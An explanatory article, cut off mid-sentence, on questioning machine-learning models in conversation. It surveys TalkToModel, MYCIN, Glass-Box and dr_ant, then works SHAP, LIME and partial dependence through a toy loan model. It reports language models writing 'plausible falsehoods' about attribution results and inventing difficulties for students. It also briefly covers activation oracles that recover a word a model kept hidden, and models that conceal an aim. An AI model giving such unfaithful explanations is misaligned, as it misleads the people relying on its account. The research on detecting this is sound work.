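# Questioning Machine-Learning Models in Conversation: How It Works and What the Answers Reveal

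## What it means to question a trained model in conversation

In conversational explanation, a person asks a computer program questions about a machine-learning model and gets answers, both in ordinary language. People want to know why the model gave a certain result, what would have changed it, and where the model tends to go wrong. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) includes a typical exchange with a dialogue program called TalkToModel. The user asks what a model predicts for patients older than 30, and how those predictions would change if body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) went up by 10. The program answers that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients, and for 69.9% after the increase.

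The model in this exchange is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, here "diabetes" and "no diabetes". A training procedure fitted its rules to the records of past patients. The model takes eight values, or features, for each patient, including age, BMI, blood glucose and a score for family history. It uses these to compute a predicted probability of diabetes between 0 and 1, and a cut-off turns that probability into a label. The two percentages are based on these labels. The model labels 53.2% of the over-30s "diabetes", some of whom may be only just above the cut-off.

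To get the second figure, the program added 10 to the BMI entry of every patient over 30, left the other entries alone and ran the model again. The model's label changed for at least one patient in six. This shows how the model responds to a higher BMI entry. It doesn't show what would happen to real patients who gained that much weight, since their other values would probably change too, or whether the model is right about diabetes.

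The user could not have answered the question by opening the model's file. Slack and colleagues used a gradient boosted tree, which is a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it. A person can follow a single tree, which checks whether glucose is above 125, whether BMI is above 27, and so on until it reaches a score. But the prediction comes from the sum of the scores, often over hundreds of trees, so no single tree explains it. Large neural networks are even harder to follow because they have millions or billions of numerical weights instead of trees. People can read some simpler models directly, but opaque models are often more accurate, so researchers developed post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a prediction produced after training without changing the model.

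### Who gives the answer

The *target model* is the model that the questions are about. There are three main arrangements for who or what answers those questions.

In TalkToModel, a *conversational layer* separate from the target model answers the user's questions. It interprets each question, calls an *explanation tool* (a program that computes something about the target model) and puts the result into words. The tool may rerun the model on edited data, as with the BMI question. It may also estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction (feature attribution) or search for a small change to the input that would flip the prediction (a counterfactual explanation). The evidence for an answer is the tool's computation, which anyone with access to the tool and the target model can repeat.

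The quality of this evidence varies, though. Later in the same conversation, the user asks how important BMI is, and the program gives it an average rank of 2.86 among the eight features. No single run of the model produces that figure. It depends on how a method defines importance, and methods define it differently.

People can also ask a language model to explain its own answers. For example, someone might ask it whether a patient is likely to have heart disease, then ask why. The reply to the second question is a *self-explanation*. The same network that produced the answer generates this explanation as more text, without a separate calculation, having learned to explain from examples of people explaining things. Any evidence behind the explanation comes from the network's access to its own workings, and it seems to have some. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues,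 2026) compared self-explanations with explanations that other models wrote for the same answers. The self-explanations were more useful for predicting what the model would do on related questions, even when the other models were stronger.

In the newest arrangement, a second model reads the internal states of the first. A language model converts the words it receives into long lists of numbers, transforms these lists through a stack of layers, and converts the result back into words. The intermediate lists are its *activations*. They change with each text the model processes, unlike its weights, which stay fixed after training. Activations can carry information that never appears in the output, but a person can't interpret a list of several thousand decimals by reading it.

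Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer plain-English questions about such lists. In one test, the target model gave hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without ever writing it. The researchers copied the target model's activations into the oracle's input and asked about the secret. The oracle got the word right only about a fifth of the time, but the best earlier method for looking inside the model was right 4% of the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related design that uses two models. One puts an activation into words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. A close match between the rebuilt activation and the original counts in favour of the description.

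Here the answer is based on the model's internal state, which a conversational layer over tools usually can't draw on as directly. But a language model still writes the answer, and language models make things up. Anthropic shows a description that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) also points out that an oracle answers in a plain sentence, with no sign of how certain the answer is.

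### Faithfulness and plausibility

In all three arrangements, the user gets a fluent sentence and has to decide how much to trust it. It is easy to confuse an explanation's *faithfulness*, which is how well it matches what the target model does or computes, with its *plausibility*, which is how convincing it sounds to a person. The distinction is older, but much later work cites the statement of it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020).

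A variant of the diabetes model shows that an explanation can sound reasonable without being faithful to the model. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) removed glucose from the data and retrained the classifier on the remaining features. If a language model said that this classifier flagged a patient because of high glucose, the explanation would be wrong, because the classifier never received a glucose value. A doctor would still find it reasonable. A printout of every tree in the classifier, by contrast, would be perfectly faithful but useless to someone asking why the patient was flagged.

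Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. If the judge assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Reading an explanation carefully is not enough to judge whether it is faithful to the model, because anyone who knew the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decides. This matters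 for any user study of conversational explanation, because user performance is the natural thing to measure.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the model, so for some inputs it will be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that the useful question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

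### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can produce different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. One of the more practical proxies is *counterfactual simulatability*, which measures whether an explanation lets an observer predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs.

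*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's explanation lets a reader predict its answers to related questions. In one example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader should now expect it to answer "yes" for penguins. If it does, the explanation is faithful to the model even though it is false about birds, because it let the reader predict the model's wrong answer.

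The procedure starts with a model's explanation and generates related questions. People work out which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question, and the experimenters discard the questions for which it implies none. The model then answers the rest, and the explanation's precision is the share of the model's answers that match the implied ones. GPT-4, for instance, said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there do not commonly eat pork. That reasoning implies that pork belly should be hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it was not. A second score, generality, measures how varied the questions are, because an explanation that applies to very few cases can easily get high precision. Precision on yes-or-no questions was about 80% for the models of 2023, and it did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

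A figure like 80% is hard to interpret alone, because an observer might have guessed most of the answers without any explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore have the observer (another language model) predict twice, without the explanation and then with it, and they report

(accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it adds 6 of the 20 available points, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues found that this share ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 recent models. On these numbers, self-explanations carry information about behaviour, but most of the observer's errors remain. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a similar before-and-after design to human users.

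Passing such a test does not establish how a model works internally. Two pocket calculators can return the same products while one adds repeatedly and the other looks the answer up in a table, so correctly predicting their outputs does not show which method each uses. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, make this argument about behavioural tests in general. A language model might produce its answer by one internal process and its explanation by another, and the two could still agree. In their view, the tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful.

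*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) argues that if an experimenter changes an input and the output changes, the experimenter has learned that the model's reasoning depends on that input in that context. An explanation may or may not reflect this dependence. The paper adds that tests that look inside a model are not automatically more robust.

Both sides seem right about different questions. A loan applicant who asks what would change the decision needs to know how the output depends on the inputs, which behavioural tests address. Someone who suspects a model of concealing an aim needs to know how it gets from input to output, and correct predictions of its outputs on the inputs tried so far are weaker evidence about that.

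### Where a tool-based answer can go wrong

When a conversational layer sits on top of explanation tools, an answer reaches the user in three steps, and any one can fail while the other two work.

The program can misinterpret the question. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TalkToModel. A user asked what the diabetes model would predict if glucose were 50 and learned that the answer was still "no diabetes". The user then asked, "What if it was 105?" The program kept glucose at 50, set BMI to 105 and reported that diabetes was likely. The user had meant glucose, and with glucose at 105 the model predicts no diabetes. The reply may have accurately reported the model's prediction for a BMI of 105, but the user could catch the mistake only because the reply included the values the program had used.

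The tool can misdescribe the model. A feature attribution is an estimate, and different methods often give different estimates for the same prediction. Kim and colleagues warn that a language model can turn a noisy estimate into coherent, authoritative prose, so that the user cannot see the noise. Rerunning the model avoids this problem. The 69.9% in the opening exchange is a count of what the model outputs on the edited records. But it covers only one edit to one group of patients, and it does not explain how the model gets from BMI to a label.

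The wording can misstate what the tool returned. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often this happens. They took people whom a classifier had marked for an unfavourable decision, computed attributions with SHAP, a widely used method, and had five language models turn the results into prose. In a set of German loan records, having no checking account often counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described this counterintuitive effect correctly, even though the SHAP value was in its prompt. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such misstatements plausible falsehoods. Most of them present a favourable feature as a reason for the refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, giving the right direction of influence 98.6% of the time, while the two smallest models did so 71% and 76% of the time.

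Some of the errors occurred because there was nothing negative to report. In another dataset, a third of the students received an unfavourable decision even though all three top features pointed towards passing. Two of the language models then invented difficulties and wrote that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past".

Nguyen and colleagues use the term *response-to-tool faithfulness* for how well the worded answer preserves what the tool returned. They stress that a response can be faithful to a misleading tool output. TalkToModel achieves high response-to-tool faithfulness simply by inserting numbers into prewritten sentences, but it still misinterpreted 105 as a BMI.

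These failures look alike to the user, but they call for different checks. Comparing the user's words with the calculation that ran can reveal a misread question. Finding out whether the tool misdescribed the model requires testing the claim on the target model itself. Misstated results are the easiest to catch, since the tool's output is on record and can be compared with the prose. A self-explanation comes with no such record, which is a large part of why researchers test it by checking whether the model behaves as it predicts.

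## What people ask a model: from MYCIN to dr_ant

MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s that advised doctors on infections, was one of the first programs that people could question about its conclusions. It worked out which bacterium was probably responsible and which drugs might treat it. Medical experts supplied its knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules, and it was not trained on patient records. The program chained the rules together, asking the doctor for facts as it went, and kept a record of its reasoning.

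*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts a doctor to say whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN responds that this will help to determine the organism's category, and lists three facts already established about the organism's staining, shape and use of oxygen. It then prints the rule it is trying to apply, Rule 037. Under this rule, if those three facts hold and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8, where 1 is certainty) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae family. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN responds that the category is needed for Rule 003, which helps to identify the organism.

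The doctor can also type HOW to see where an established fact came from. MYCIN cites Rule 027 for the organism's use of oxygen. For the staining result, it replies "You said so" and gives the question number.

These answers came from a log called the history tree. For each goal, such as identifying the organism, the log recorded which rules MYCIN had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. Templates turned the rules into English, which was manageable because the experts' rules used only 60 kinds of building block. The log could also be used to explain why MYCIN had not reached a particular conclusion. When a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the answer was that the only rule for streptococcus required a round organism, and this one was a rod.

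MYCIN's explanations were faithful by design, because it printed the same rules that had produced the conclusion. It could still misread a question, which it interpreted by matching the doctor's words against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 words. It restated each WHY question in full so that the doctor could spot a mistake.

Software can also log every step of a learned model, but a reader would learn little from the log. Each step in MYCIN was a medical inference that an expert had written down, while a learned model's steps are only arithmetic. A readable explanation of a learned model therefore has to summarise or approximate those steps, and it can be inaccurate.

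MYCIN could show that it had used a rule, but even a perfect replay could not explain why the rule was sound. A doctor might ask, for example, why catching an infection outside hospital should point to enterobacteriaceae. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that rules of this kind compress an underlying understanding of disease, and that only this deeper knowledge can justify them.

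### Glass-Box: four ways of asking about a refusal

A learned model can keep something like MYCIN's guarantee if it is simple enough. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes Glass-Box, a voice-operated device that explained credit decisions. The decisions came from a single decision tree fitted to German credit records, and the explanations came directly from that tree. Users chose one of ten fictional applicants by scanning a printed card, because dictating 13 personal details had proved too slow. They could then change details aloud, such as by saying that the applicant was 27, not 45.

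Glass-Box answered "Why?" with a counterfactual, for example that the decision would have been different if the applicant had been older than 25. By default it gave the counterfactual with the fewest changes. "Why despite?" excluded any features the user named, so a user could ask for an explanation that didn't involve age. "Why given?" required the named features to appear. With "What if?", the user proposed the change and the device reported the resulting decision. Repeating a "Why?" question produced further counterfactuals until none remained.

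Users could also ask whether the decision was fair. Glass-Box then looked for a counterfactual that changed a protected attribute, such as age or gender, and reported unfair treatment if it found one. This test is narrow because it would miss a model that disadvantages a group through another feature that correlates with gender.

Sokol and Flach showed the device to six experts at an AI conference and eleven visitors at a research festival. They approached only people who already wanted to try it, and the feedback was informal, so it is weak evidence about how well the explanations worked. Most people enjoyed talking to the device, though some found its voice "clunky" and read the answers instead. Many said the restricted questions gave them information that the default explanation had not. Their most common worry was that they couldn't argue with it or persuade it that a decision was wrong.

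More troublingly, people tended to apply an explanation of one applicant to similar applicants, for whom it might not hold. Users came away with false beliefs about the tree even though the explanations were faithful to it. The explanations also created a security risk. A counterfactual about being "older than 25" reveals that the tree splits applicants at 25, and someone who asked enough questions could reconstruct the whole tree.

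Building the device took so much work that Sokol and Flach advised other researchers to consider "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine.

### dr_ant: collecting the questions

Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, built a working chatbot, dr_ant, to collect questions on a large scale. Users asked it about a random forest (many decision trees whose outputs are combined) that estimated a passenger's chance of surviving the sinking of the Titanic. They could describe themselves as passengers or take on one of two ready-made characters. The bot could give a survival estimate, show how the estimate changed with one feature, and show how much each feature had contributed. Users could type anything, including questions the bot could not answer.

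Kuźba and Biecek collected more than 1,000 dialogues and used an early batch to improve the bot's language handling. They analyzed dialogues from a separate two-week period, excluding irrelevant conversations and those with fewer than three user messages. This left 621 conversations containing 5,675 messages, with a median of seven per conversation. They grouped similar questions by hand and counted the conversations in which each type appeared at least once.

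"Why" questions appeared in 73 conversations and "what if" questions in 72. In 57, users asked what the bot knew about them, but this was the only question the interface suggested with a button. Questions about the data, such as how many women had survived, came up in 54. Less often, users asked about the importance of features (31), how to improve one's chances (24), comparisons between groups such as ticket classes (22), and who had the best or worst chance (20). Only 14 conversations included a question about the model itself, such as its algorithm or accuracy.

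Even the most common type appeared in only about 12% of conversations. The counts add up to 368, so at least 253 of the 621 conversations contained none of these questions. Those users may have just entered their details and asked for their chances.

Only one conversation included an explicit question about why two passengers got different predictions. But people often made comparisons indirectly, by following up with "what about Jack" or asking why their chance was "so low", which implies they had expected a higher one.

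Some users asked about nationality, race and income, none of which were inputs to the model. Saying that income had no effect on the prediction would be literally true but misleading, because income is strongly correlated with fare and ticket class, which the model did use. Users also asked about the dataset and the algorithm, but Kuźba and Biecek had not designed the bot to answer most of those questions.

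The counts are better evidence of which questions people ask than of how common those questions are among the public. Most users came from the data science community, and some may have seen a demonstration of dr_ant first. The bot also handled "what if" questions well, which could have encouraged people to ask more of them.

### Who should choose the explanation?

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who already used explanation tools, and asked what they would want from such a system. Many imagined questioning a model as they would question a colleague about a diagnosis or a financial risk. Twenty-four of the 26 wanted a system that did not require them to learn and write commands, and 23 wanted it to remember the conversation so that they could ask follow-up questions. Twenty-four wanted it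 to state how accurate each explanation was, and one of them complained, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" The interviewees had only imagined such a system, so their answers show what they found lacking in existing tools, but not whether conversation would fix it.

Seventeen also wanted the system to decide which explanation to run. This is understandable because, although all 26 had used SHAP and a similar method called LIME, only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method.

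But this wish covers two choices. The first is what kind of explanation to give, and the user's question is a good guide to that. Someone who asks what would reverse a decision, for example, needs a counterfactual. The second is which method to use to produce that kind of explanation, and the question doesn't determine this. LIME and SHAP can both be used to find the most important features, but they may give different results.

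Such conflicts are common. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to decide.

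So users would not necessarily choose better than the system. But a user who runs two methods can see when they conflict, which isn't possible if the system silently picks one. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the system's designer then makes the choice and may have practical reasons for it, such as LIME often being faster. The system also can't easily report how accurate its explanations are, as 24 interviewees wanted, because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with.

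Even when the system picks a suitable kind of explanation, users may keep an earlier misunderstanding. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a model that scored credit applications. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones for the original prediction, but a minor feature may be the easiest one to push over the threshold. A chatbot then matched each question to a suitable explanation, but this did not reliably correct such mistakes. One participant read an explanation of feature importance and still treated the counterfactual's features as the important ones.

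Xuan and colleagues then changed the chatbot to tell users what the explanation in front of them could not show, and why, before offering one that could. They tested this online with 316 people, who later answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help. Among people who saw feature-importance explanations, average accuracy was 49% with the explanation alone, 62% when the chatbot only pointed out the explanation's limits, and 76% when it also supplied a second explanation.

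The right answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", so participants could have scored higher just by becoming more suspicious. But accuracy on the other four questions also rose, from 68% to 80% with the full chatbot. The online experiment had no group whose chatbot chose explanations without discussing their limits, so the evidence that choosing alone is not enough comes from the nine interviews. Still, it seems reasonable to let the system choose explanations, as the 17 practitioners wanted, only if it also tells them what it chose and what that explanation leaves unanswered.

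### A bank of questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, started from the explanation methods that already existed and listed the questions each could answer. They added questions about the model's data, output and performance, which gave them nine types, and discussed these with 20 designers and other practitioners working on AI products at IBM. The result, the XAI question bank, became a standard list of what users might ask. In a follow-up, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, matched each type to what an answer should contain. For a model that decides on loans, the types look like this:

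| Type | Example | What an answer should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did the model refuse this applicant? | The features that decided the case, a rule it fits, or similar cases with the same result |
| Why not | Why didn't the model approve her? | The changes needed for approval, or the features that guarantee refusal |
| What if | What if she asked for a smaller loan? | The prediction after that change |
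| How to be that | What is the least she would have to change to get approval? | Features that would alter the prediction if they changed |
| How to still be this | How much more could an approved applicant borrow and still get approval? | Ranges or rules that keep the prediction the same |
| How | How does the model decide in general? | Its overall logic, or just its main features |
| Data | Whose records did the model learn from? | The source, size, coverage and possible biases of the training data |
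| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy, uncertainty, strengths and limitations |
| Output | What should a loan officer do with the score? | The scope of the output and how to use it |

The usual answer to "how to be that" is the smallest change that would give a different prediction, and the usual answer to "how to still be this" is the largest change that would leave the prediction the same.

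The practitioners often ranked "why" and "why not" at the top. Users tended to ask why after a surprising result, so they also wanted to know why the expected result had not occurred. One practitioner described a LIME explanation that gave the boot cut of a pair of trousers as the reason they were predicted not to sell. She wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference, but the explanation did not include that.

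Performance repeatedly came last, which surprised the researchers. Practitioners doubted that an accuracy figure would mean much to most users, who needed to know whether the model was good enough for their purpose.

"What if" and the two "how to" types also ranked low, accounting for only 3 of the 170 user questions gathered in the interviews. With dr_ant, by contrast, "what if" was almost as common as "why". One likely reason for the difference is that dr_ant answered such questions, while few commercial products did at the time. People may not ask for something until they know they can have it. If so, counts of past questions are a poor guide to what users will ask a new system.

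Classifying a question does not guarantee that the model can answer it. In the 2021 study, nine doctors and research nurses discussed a planned system for predicting medical emergencies. One asked whether she could adjust a patient's care to reduce the risk, which Liao and colleagues classed as "how to be that". A counterfactual can show her which changes to the record would lower the predicted risk but, as with the BMI example, not which treatment would help the patient.

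The bank has gaps because of how Liao, Gruen and Miller built it. They spoke to designers at one company instead of users, and their starting list contained only questions that existing methods could address. Of the 170 user questions, 46 did not fit any of the nine types. Excluding 22 that applied only to particular products leaves 24 out of 148, about one in six. Some of these were about how the system would change over time, what a term meant, or what had happened to other users.

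Later researchers have nonetheless used the bank to evaluate conversational systems, including TalkToModel. The test questions in the user study for *SimXAI*, published in October 2026, still covered several of the bank's categories. A system can do well on such a test and still be unable to help the dr_ant user who asked about income or the Glass-Box visitor who wanted to dispute the decision.

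## The explanation methods behind the answers, worked through on one loan applicant

Once a conversational system has recognised a "why" question, it can use one of several methods to compute an answer. Their differences are easiest to see on a model small enough to write out in full. The invented lending model below takes two yes-or-no inputs, high income (I) and good credit history (H), and gives a probability of approval. The lender approves any applicant whose probability is above 0.5.

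| High income (I) | Good credit history (H) | Approval probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 | Refused |
| Yes | No | 0.2 | Refused |
| No | Yes | 0.6 | Approved |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Approved |

Write the model as f(I,H), where I is high income, H is good history, and each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The applicant has a high income and a good history, so her probability is f(1,1) = 0.9. She is thinking of taking a lower-paid job, so she wants to know how much her income counted.

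High income adds 30 percentage points to the score of people with a good credit history, but it doesn't change the score of people with a poor one, who get 0.2 whatever their income. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. It is the main reason the methods below give different answers about the same applicant.

### Shapley values

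Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. When researchers use them to explain a prediction, the features are the players. The payoff is the gap between the applicant's probability and that of a baseline, or reference applicant. Suppose the baseline applicant has neither a high income nor a good history and scores 0.2, while the real applicant scores 0.9. There are then 70 percentage points to divide among the features.

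The calculation turns the baseline applicant into the real one by changing one feature at a time, in every possible order. If income changes first, the probability stays at 0.2, so income contributes 0. Changing history then raises the probability to 0.9, so history contributes 0.70. If history changes first, it contributes 0.40 (from 0.2 to 0.6) and income contributes 0.30 (from 0.6 to 0.9). A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the orders, which is 0.15 for income and 0.55 for history. The two values add up to 0.70, the gap between the two applicants' probabilities.

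For a model with n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other features, including the empty group. S contains |S| features, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features have the applicant's values. The last bracket is what feature i adds to the group, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For income in the loan model, the two groups are the empty group and "history", each with a weight of one half, so the sum is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.15.

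The number of groups doubles with each added feature. Two features require 4 values of v, the eight features of the diabetes model require 256, and twenty features require more than a million. Most software therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of groups, but for decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm can use the trees' structure to calculate the values exactly.

Researchers had used Shapley values to explain predictions before, but Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP and gave an influential argument for preferring these values. They showed that, among explanations that write a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, and a missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much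 as before to every combination of other features, its contribution must not fall.

This uniqueness holds only after someone has decided what a "missing" feature means. Suppose the baseline is instead an applicant with a good history but not a high income, whose probability is 0.6. History gets 0 because both applicants have a good one, and income gets 0.30 because it raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9. Income has gone from a minor factor to the only one, although the model and the applicant haven't changed. Both sets of numbers are valid, but the first compares her with someone who has neither advantage, and the second with someone who lacks only the high income.

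In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a similar example for integrated gradients, a related method for neural networks. When a model's output is the product of two inputs, changing the baseline can move the credit from an even split to one input alone. They argue that nobody can interpret an attribution without knowing the baseline.

SHAP software usually averages over a sample of records instead of using a single baseline. If the four kinds of applicant in the loan model were equally common, the average probability would be 0.475. Income would then get about 11 points and history about 31.

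Correlated features raise a harder problem. Suppose that half of all past applicants had both advantages and half had neither, so that income and history always went together. Lundberg and Lee's definition fills in a missing feature from people who share the applicant's known features. Her high income then reveals her good history, and vice versa, so the two features split the 35-point gap equally, at 17.5 points each. But this is hard to compute for real data, so the usual shortcut treats the features as independent and fills in missing values from any record. That produces applicants with a high income and a poor history, who never occur in the data, and it gives income 7.5 points and history 27.5.

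In the loan-default model that Pratama and Tseng (2026) built for *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, whether an applicant had defaulted before ranked 16th of 17 features by SHAP importance, because the lender's own loan grade already reflected this. Like dr_ant's users asking about income, an applicant who asked about a past default could get an answer that is true of the model but misleading.

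### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates the model near one case with a simple formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* The program makes altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then fits a formula to the model's outputs, usually one that adds up a fixed amount for each feature.

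The loan applicant has only four possible versions. In this example, her own version has a weight of 1, the two versions with one feature changed have a weight of ½ each, and the version with both changed has a weight of ¼. The program chooses a, b and c in the formula a + b×I + c×H to minimise the weighted sum of the squared errors. The solution is roughly 0.07 + 0.20×I + 0.60×H, so LIME gives income 0.20 and history 0.60.

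A shorter calculation can check this. Income adds 30 points for people with a good history and 0 for people with a poor one. The versions with a good history count twice as much, so the average is (2×30 + 0) ÷ 3 = 20. History adds 70 points with a high income and 40 without, which gives (2×70 + 40) ÷ 3 = 60.

In general, LIME chooses the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

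where z is an altered version, f(z) is the model's output for it, and π(z) is its weight. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which keeps the formula short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues set π(z) to exp(−D² ÷ σ²), where D is the distance from the original case and σ controls how quickly the weight falls off.

LIME's answers depend on σ, which sets how much the more distant versions of the applicant count. If all four versions counted equally, LIME would give income 15 points and history 55, the same as the Shapley values against the applicant with neither. If the distant versions hardly counted, the points would approach 30 for income and 70 for history. Nothing about the applicant or the model determines which σ is right.

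Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for choosing its settings by rule of thumb and noted that its contributions may not add up to the prediction. For the loan applicant, the contributions add up to 0.87, but the model's output is 0.90. Lundberg and Lee also worked out which weights would make the same kind of fit return Shapley values, and built the KernelSHAP method on this result. LIME and SHAP are therefore closely related, and much of the difference between them comes from the weights and from how they fill in missing features.

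A rough imitation can still show that a model is unreliable. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time on new examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the examples containing that word were labeled atheism. Anyone who saw the explanation would know not to trust the classifier elsewhere, even without the exact weight of each word, whereas the loan applicant wants a specific number.

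### Partial dependence

Partial dependence describes the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) defines it as the average prediction when one feature is set to a given value for everybody and the other features keep their values in the data.

Suppose again that the four kinds of applicant are equally common. If everyone had a high income, half would score 0.2 and half 0.9, for an average of 0.55. If nobody had a high income, half would score 0.2 and half 0.6, for an average of 0.40. The effect of income is the difference between these averages, 15 points.

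This happens to match the Shapley value calculated against the applicant with neither advantage. But the Shapley value averages over the orders in which one person's features can change, while partial dependence averages over the people in the data. If nine in ten applicants had a good history, its estimate of income's effect would be 27 points, even though the model had not changed.

A partial dependence figure is a good answer to "How does income affect approvals in general?" The loan-approval interface built for *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) showed users a partial dependence plot when they asked how a feature influenced creditworthiness in general, and SHAP values when they asked which features mattered most for the current prediction. The applicant's question about her new job is not about a feature's general influence or about which features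 mattered most.

### Running the model on a changed input

The simplest way to find out what would happen without the high income is to change that input and run the model again. The result is f(0,1) = 0.6, so her probability would fall by 30 points and the lender would still approve the loan. Without the good history, the result is f(1,0) = 0.2, and the lender would refuse the loan. Each of these what-if queries needs only one run.

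Suppose a conversational layer has only the Shapley values of 0.15 and 0.55 to put into words. It could easily produce "Without your high income, your chance of approval would fall by 15 points." This is false, because it implies a probability of 0.75 and the model's output without the high income is 0.6. The 15 points are the average of a 30-point effect, which applies to her, and a zero effect, which applies only to people with a poor credit history. LIME's figure of 20 points could be misread in the same way.

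Sarpong and Commey report that published papers make almost the same claim, that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. They say that no standard attribution method supports this without strong extra assumptions. In the loan example, the reading happens to be true for the baseline that lacks only the high income, because that baseline differs from the applicant in only one feature. A user who saw just "income: 0.15" or "income: 0.30" could not tell which case applied.

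It might seem that a more careful language model could work out the right answer from the Shapley values. It could not, because the values don't contain the necessary information. Here are three constructed models that all give 0.2 to an applicant with neither advantage and 0.9 to an applicant with both:

| Model | High income only | Good history only | Shapley values (income, history) | If the applicant lost her high income |
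|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loan model | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15, 0.55 | Falls 30 points |
| Second model | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.15, 0.55 | Falls 15 points |
| Third model | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.15, 0.55 | Rises 5 points |

The Shapley values measured against the applicant with neither advantage are identical, but the answers to her question differ. In the third model, a high income counts slightly against someone with a good history. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general result of this kind for methods, such as SHAP, whose contributions add up to the gap from the baseline and which explain a sum of models by adding up the models' explanations. If the class of models is flexible enough, two models can respond to a feature in opposite ways near an applicant and still receive the same attribution for it. A user who has only the attribution can then do no better than guess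 which way changing the feature would move the prediction.

Better wording in the conversational layer therefore can't fix the problem. The system has to run the model again, as Kim and colleagues later had theirs do for a language model's claims about a prediction.

### Counterfactual search

In a counterfactual search, the program has to find the change itself, normally the smallest one that reverses the decision. If x is the applicant and x′ an altered version of her, the task is to

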